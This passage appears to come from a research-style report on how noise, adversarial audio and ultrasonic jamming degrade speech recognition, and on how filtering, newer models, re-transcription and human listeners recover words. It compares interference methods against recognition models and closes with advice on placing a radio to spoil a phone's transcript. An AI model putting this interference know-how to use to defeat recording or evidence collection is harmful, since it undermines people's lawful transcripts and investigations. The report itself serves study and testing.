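The table separates ultrasonic jamming from adversarial audio because a jammer doesn't need to fit its sound to a recognition model.

| | Everyday interference | Adversarial audio | Ultrasonic jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | None | Machine-learning expertise to create it, little to run a finished tool | Electronics expertise to build a jammer, little to use one |
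| Equipment | A voice, a radio or a pen | A computer that alters the voice before others receive it, or a loudspeaker for live masking | Ultrasonic speakers near the recorder |
| Audibility | Usually obvious to everyone | From barely noticeable to harsh; AudioShield's voice sounds clearly altered | Little or nothing in the room, noise in the recording |
| Control over the output | No practical control over which words appear | Chosen text is possible with full access; AudioShield only makes the text wrong | No control over which words appear |
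| Transfer between services | Needs no fitting, but the damage varies; WER in babble ranged from 39% to 95% | Strong between a public model and its fine-tuned copies, often weak between unrelated models; AudioShield is an exception | Depends mainly on the microphone |
| Evidence on 2025–2026 systems | Eleven systems tested in autumn 2026 with babble, television and whispering | Fifty clips on Google's service in *IO-RAE*; AudioShield's tests probably used 2024 versions | The 87% figure dates from 2020, and Spectre I's performance is unconfirmed |

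## What noise filtering, newer models and human listeners recover

When noise ruins one transcript of a recording, a model trained on noisier speech may still recognise the words, and so may someone who filters the recording or plays it again.

### Training on noisy speech

Much of modern recognisers' resistance to noise comes from their training data. Some of this data is already noisy, such as the soundtracks of online videos. Developers can make more by mixing noise into clean recordings and keeping the original transcripts as the correct answers. This trains the model to produce the same transcript with or without background noise, such as a running fan.

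*Too Good to Be True* compared several recognisers on sentences with noise at SNRs from −2.5 to 10 dB. QuartzNet, a small older model, had a word accuracy (100% minus the WER) of 94.6% on clean recordings and 58.2% in noise. Parakeet, an NVIDIA model trained on about 120,000 hours of speech, scored 97.0% on clean recordings and 95.0% in noise. The models also differ in size and design, so training may not explain the whole gap.

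Noise training can make small models worse at recognising clean speech. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compared versions of Whisper trained on Javanese and Sundanese, with and without added noise. For the smallest model, in one of the two languages, noise training lowered the WER at 0 dB from 101% to 91% but raised it on clean speech from 60% to 65%. The two versions had equal error rates at a noise level between 5 and 10 dB. Error rates this high make both versions unusable, but the same trade-off could affect any recogniser small enough to run on a cheap device.

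A model can learn to ignore fan noise because transcripts never include it. Babble probably still causes so many errors because the model has to transcribe speech, so it can't learn to ignore voices in general.

### Noise suppression

MetricGAN+, an open noise filter, works on a spectrogram. A neural network multiplies each cell by a factor, ideally near 1 where speech dominates and near 0 where noise does, and the program turns the result back into sound. This can remove a steady hum with little damage to the speech, because the hum stays in a few frequency bands. But when an "s" and a running tap share a cell, the filter applies the same factor to both, so it either leaves noise in or takes speech out.

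*When De-noising Hurts* tested this filter on 500 mock medical consultations, in their original form and with nine combinations of noise type and level. The filter raised the error rates of all four recognisers in all ten conditions, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper large-v3's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8% and that of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 from 7.3% to 12.3%. With short noises such as beeps and slamming doors at the same level, Whisper's rate rose from 8.0% to 17.7%, so the filter seems a poor remedy for knocks. EkaCare, which ran the study, had its own recogniser in the test, and the noise was digitally mixed.

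*Too Good to Be True* tried five other filters and had 20 people transcribe the audio. The table shows word accuracy, so higher is better.

| | Clean | Noisy, unfiltered | Noisy, best filter | Noisy, worst filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
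| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |

All five noise filters helped QuartzNet recognize speech, and four helped wav2vec 2.0, but all five made recognition worse for Parakeet, Whisper and human listeners. The same filter performed worst for all four models and the human listeners. It also had the highest score on SCOREQ, an automatic measure of sound quality, so a filter that makes speech sound cleaner can still make it harder to understand.

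Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found the same with SAM-Audio, a large model that extracts a sound from a recording based on a written description. Filtering brought 72% of the English clips closer to the clean originals but raised the WER of Whisper's base version from 10.5% to 21.7%. Some of their other results look unreliable. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 119% on the unfiltered English clips, far worse than the smallest version, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

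Filtering can still help. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier test in which it cut the WER by more than 30% on CHiME-4, a collection of speech recorded in noisy places. *Too Good to Be True* cites work that attributes recognition errors in filtered speech more to the artefacts filters add than to the noise they leave behind, and that recommends mixing some of the original recording back in. The recent tests all used separate filters, so they don't show that a service's built-in filter does harm. Testers should compare results with that filter on and off if the service allows it. They should also check whether the computer is filtering the audio, because operating systems often suppress noise before an app receives it.

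### Separating overlapping speakers

A competing talker requires a different tool, such as the program described in *Sommelier* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The program first finds stretches of more than two seconds in which each person speaks alone, and converts each stretch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. A separation model then splits the overlapping speech into two tracks, and the program assigns each track to the person whose embedding it matches better.

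They tested this on artificial mixtures of two LibriSpeech readers. These are the WERs with both voices equally loud:

| Share of speech that overlaps | Mixed | Separated | Original single voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 48.9% | 15.6% | 5.3% |

Separating the voices recovered most of the accuracy lost to complete overlap. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers gave the program the exact times each person spoke and the mixtures had no room echo. On a real recording, the program would have to estimate those times, and it could attribute one person's words to the other. A model that produces two tracks is also of little use against the babble of nine people.

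To separate speech from music, Jung and colleagues use Demucs, a program that extracts the voice. They run it only where a detector indicates that music is likely, because it can degrade the speech. It worked substantially better on two-minute stretches than on short segments, so it suits saved recordings better than live services. They don't report how much it improves transcripts.

### Several microphones

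A second microphone adds information about direction. If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, a sound from the side reaches one about 0.3 milliseconds before the other. In beamforming, software shifts the two recordings until the speaker's voice lines up and then adds them together.

Aligning and adding the signals from M microphones multiplies the voice's amplitude by M and its power by M². Noise that differs randomly between microphones grows only M times in power, so the SNR ideally improves by 10 × log10(M), or about 6 dB for four microphones. Against a radio, the gain depends on where the radio stands, and it can shrink to almost nothing if the radio is directly behind the person speaking. The gain can also be smaller for echoes, which arrive from many directions, and for a knock on the table, which can reach every microphone through the wood. If the software aims at the wrong voice,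 it suppresses the one the user wants transcribed. If a phone saves only the combined track, nobody can re-aim the microphones later.

### Sentence context

Context helps most against brief noises and least with names, numbers and codes. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) used degraded recordings of New Jersey licence plate numbers, where knowing one character barely helps in guessing the next. People generally did better than Google's service and Whisper. Context can also make a wrong guess look convincing.

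### Live captions and saved recordings

Live captions appear before the sentence is finished. *WhisperKit* (2025), a developer's paper on live transcription, distinguishes provisional text, which the software can still correct, from confirmed text, which is final. Word error rate (WER) normally covers only the confirmed text, so it doesn't count errors that a deaf person read before they were corrected.

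The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model made fewer errors on its developer's own Chinese and English tests when it was allowed a longer delay, and the fewest when it received the whole recording. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) summarises a study of 11 services by Kuhn and colleagues, which found that accuracy in real conditions differed from accuracy in controlled tests, especially in live streaming.

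The final transcript can avoid this penalty. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) describes a method that drafts text while the person is still speaking. When the audio ends, the model compares the draft with what it would write from the complete recording, keeps everything before the first mismatch, and redoes the rest. Apart from rounding, the final text should match an ordinary transcript of the saved file, though the captions shown during the speech are still drafts.

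### Transcribing a saved recording again

Anyone who keeps the audio can transcribe it again, most simply with another service, since services differ widely on the same background babble. Mansoor and colleagues showed in tests with whispering that changing the speech detector can matter as much.

*CAST* (2026), a captioning system for unscripted television, rechecks audio that a single pass of speech detection would discard. On 100 programmes, its word error rate was 5.36%, compared with 6.99% for WhisperX, a widely used Whisper-based tool, and it left out 34% fewer words. On three public collections, it also left out fewer words but wrongly added more. The developers didn't test the system with each part switched off in turn, so it isn't clear which part recovered the words.

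Changing the settings can help even with the same model. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) reports on Whisper large-v3 with recordings of two real hospital team meetings. Removing silence, tuning the model's settings and applying a noise threshold lowered the WER from 61.8% to 49.0% on one meeting and from 27.4% to 18.8% on the other. But the best threshold differed between the meetings, and the one that worked best on the second gave a WER of 58.3% on the first, worse than using no threshold (53.4%). The researchers could identify the best threshold because they had correct transcripts, which someone working on an unknown conversation doesn't have.

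Jung and colleagues combined three recognisers, Whisper, Canary and Parakeet, instead of picking one. They aligned the outputs and accepted any word that at least two agreed on, and otherwise kept Whisper's word. This lowered the WER from 6.3% to 3.9% on LibriSpeech's harder recordings and from 12.2% to 10.7% on recorded talks. If three recognisers each got 10% of words wrong independently, two or more would be wrong on only 2.8% of words. Real gains are smaller, partly because a word that is hard for one recogniser tends to be hard for the others. Loud noise should make these shared errors more common, but neither collection included recordings with a radio playing over the speaker.

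A later model may also do better. Loakes, in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, ran the same 44-second recording through several versions of two products. The recording came from a band rehearsal, where four people talked at a distance from an iPhone, sometimes over each other and over instruments.

| System and date | Words written | Words correct, of 116 | Error rate |
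|---|---|---|---|
| Descript, earlier study (2022) | 3 | 3 | 97.4% |
| Descript, August 2023 | 59 | 31 | 73.3% |
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 21 | 81.9% |
| Whisper, June 2023 | 80 | 58 | 50.0% |
| Whisper, August 2023 | 96 | 55 | 52.6% |

The error rate is the share of spoken words that the system missed or got wrong, so extra words don't raise it. Some words that couldn't be transcribed in 2022 could be transcribed from the same file a year later. But between June and August, Whisper's transcript gained 16 words and had three fewer correct. The March run also accessed Whisper differently from the later two, so some of the improvement may not come from a newer model.

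Whisper transcribed different parts correctly in different runs. In one of the two August runs, it transcribed a remark about "another big drum fill" almost perfectly. In the other, which used an MP3 copy of the same audio, the remark became "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" Someone who compared the runs might recover more than any single run did, but would have to decide which version to believe.

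A newer version of a model can be less accurate overall. On recordings from PennSound, a poetry archive, *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports a word error rate (WER) of 10.5% for Whisper large-v2 and 15.4% for large-v3. Extra words added by the model account for 4.6 points of the 4.9-point increase.

### People and machines in the same noise

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared how well native British English listeners, wav2vec 2.0, and base and large versions of Whisper recognized spoken sentences. The sentences came without context, and few words were predictable from the ones before. Speakers wore a cotton face mask for some of the recordings. The researchers added either pub noise or steady noise with the same frequency balance as speech, at several signal-to-noise ratios.

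People beat every system except Whisper large-v3. Whisper beat them in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level, according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. People's errors tended to be fragments, which at least look incomplete to a reader. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper was more likely to fill a gap with a grammatical sentence that was completely wrong.

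Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, and later tests have found machines further ahead of human listeners in some conditions. *Too Good to Be True* reports a 2026 listening test in which people scored about nine points below Parakeet and Whisper large-v3 turbo in noise, even though they could pause and replay the audio. The listeners came from diverse backgrounds, and native speakers might have done better. The test didn't include the commercial services of autumn 2026.

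In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) compared the signal-to-noise ratios at which people and Whisper recognise half the words. For German speech in reverberant rooms, Whisper needed a ratio at least 5.9 dB higher, which means people coped with nearly four times as much noise power. This is probably partly because people have two ears. The head shields one ear from noise on the other side, and the brain uses small differences in timing and loudness between the ears to tell sounds apart. The researchers estimate that Whisper could do better than people with normal hearing on US English without echo.

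*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports a much larger human advantage. People got 80% of key words right at 0 dB, while a recogniser had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. The study had only nine volunteers and took some of its human figures from older studies, so it is weak evidence against the larger comparisons.

People and machines may also recover different words. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but that its answers differed from theirs, especially at low SNRs. Someone with both the recording and a machine transcript could use each to check the other.

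### Indistinct recordings as evidence

Forensic transcribers work on recordings that nobody can repeat, often made with hidden microphones, and have no correct text to check against. On the band rehearsal recording, eight commercial products in 14 set-ups never got more than half of the words right. In a related experiment by Fraser and colleagues, which Loakes describes, 40 people transcribed a section of the same recording. The top 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right, so most of the group did no better than Whisper's best run.

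In a more controlled study, *Transcription in noise*, Harrington asked 135 people without training in linguistics or phonetics to transcribe short extracts from mock police interviews, mixed with steady noise. They got 84.4% of words right at 6 dB, 69.2% at 0 dB and 49.4% at −3 dB. Missing words made up 57% of the errors at 6 dB and 73% at −3 dB, which suggests that people leave more out when they are unsure.

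Human listeners don't always leave out speech they can't make out. At −3 dB, one participant transcribed a remark about never getting to know the people who worked somewhere as "It's hard when you spend all day working". Harrington warns that such a transcript can prime readers to hear the wrong words when they play the recording.

Forced alignment software can make a bad transcript look better supported than it is. *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription* (2022), Loakes's earlier study, shows that the software will attach any text to any audio. On the band recording, it matched words to drumming and laughter, so neat word boundaries don't show that anyone said the words.

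### Keeping a conversation from listeners and later transcribers

If two people are talking at a table and one is recording on a phone, interference can't hide the conversation from that person, because the two have to understand each other. They can also watch each other's lips and ask for a repeat. It is easier to keep the conversation from someone at the next table, who hears the voices more faintly.

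The phone is a harder case. If it picked up exactly the sound the people hear, few noise levels would spoil its transcript and still leave the conversation intelligible, especially with the best models. Placing the noise source closer to the phone than to the people can widen that range. In open air, a radio 25 centimetres from the phone and a metre from both people is about 12 dB louder at the phone than at their ears. If the voices also travel a metre to the phone, an SNR of 5 dB at the ears becomes −7 dB at the phone. That could well ruin a live transcript, but only if the person with the radio knows where the phone is.

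A later transcriber starts with the same −7 dB recording but has more time. If the radio carried one clear voice, separation software might remove some of it. If it played a known song, the transcriber could obtain the track, align it with the recording and subtract part of it, although some of the room's echo would remain. Several services could each recover a few words, and so could a listener who knows the people and the subject. Some sounds can't be recovered, such as a consonant buried under a much louder noise or lost when the recording clipped, and the person who made the noise can't tell which words they belonged to.

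The transcriber also doesn't need every word. In "Move the Leeds delivery to the seventh", the town and the date may be enough. If each attempt had a 30% chance of catching the date and the attempts were independent, five attempts would catch it at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Real attempts fail together far more often than independent ones would, so the true figure would be lower, and the transcriber might still have to choose between "seventh" and "eleventh".

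To test such protection fairly, researchers would give the saved recording to several services and to listeners who know the topic, with filtering and replay allowed. They would then count every key word that any service or listener recovered, along with the wrong words reported with equal confidence.
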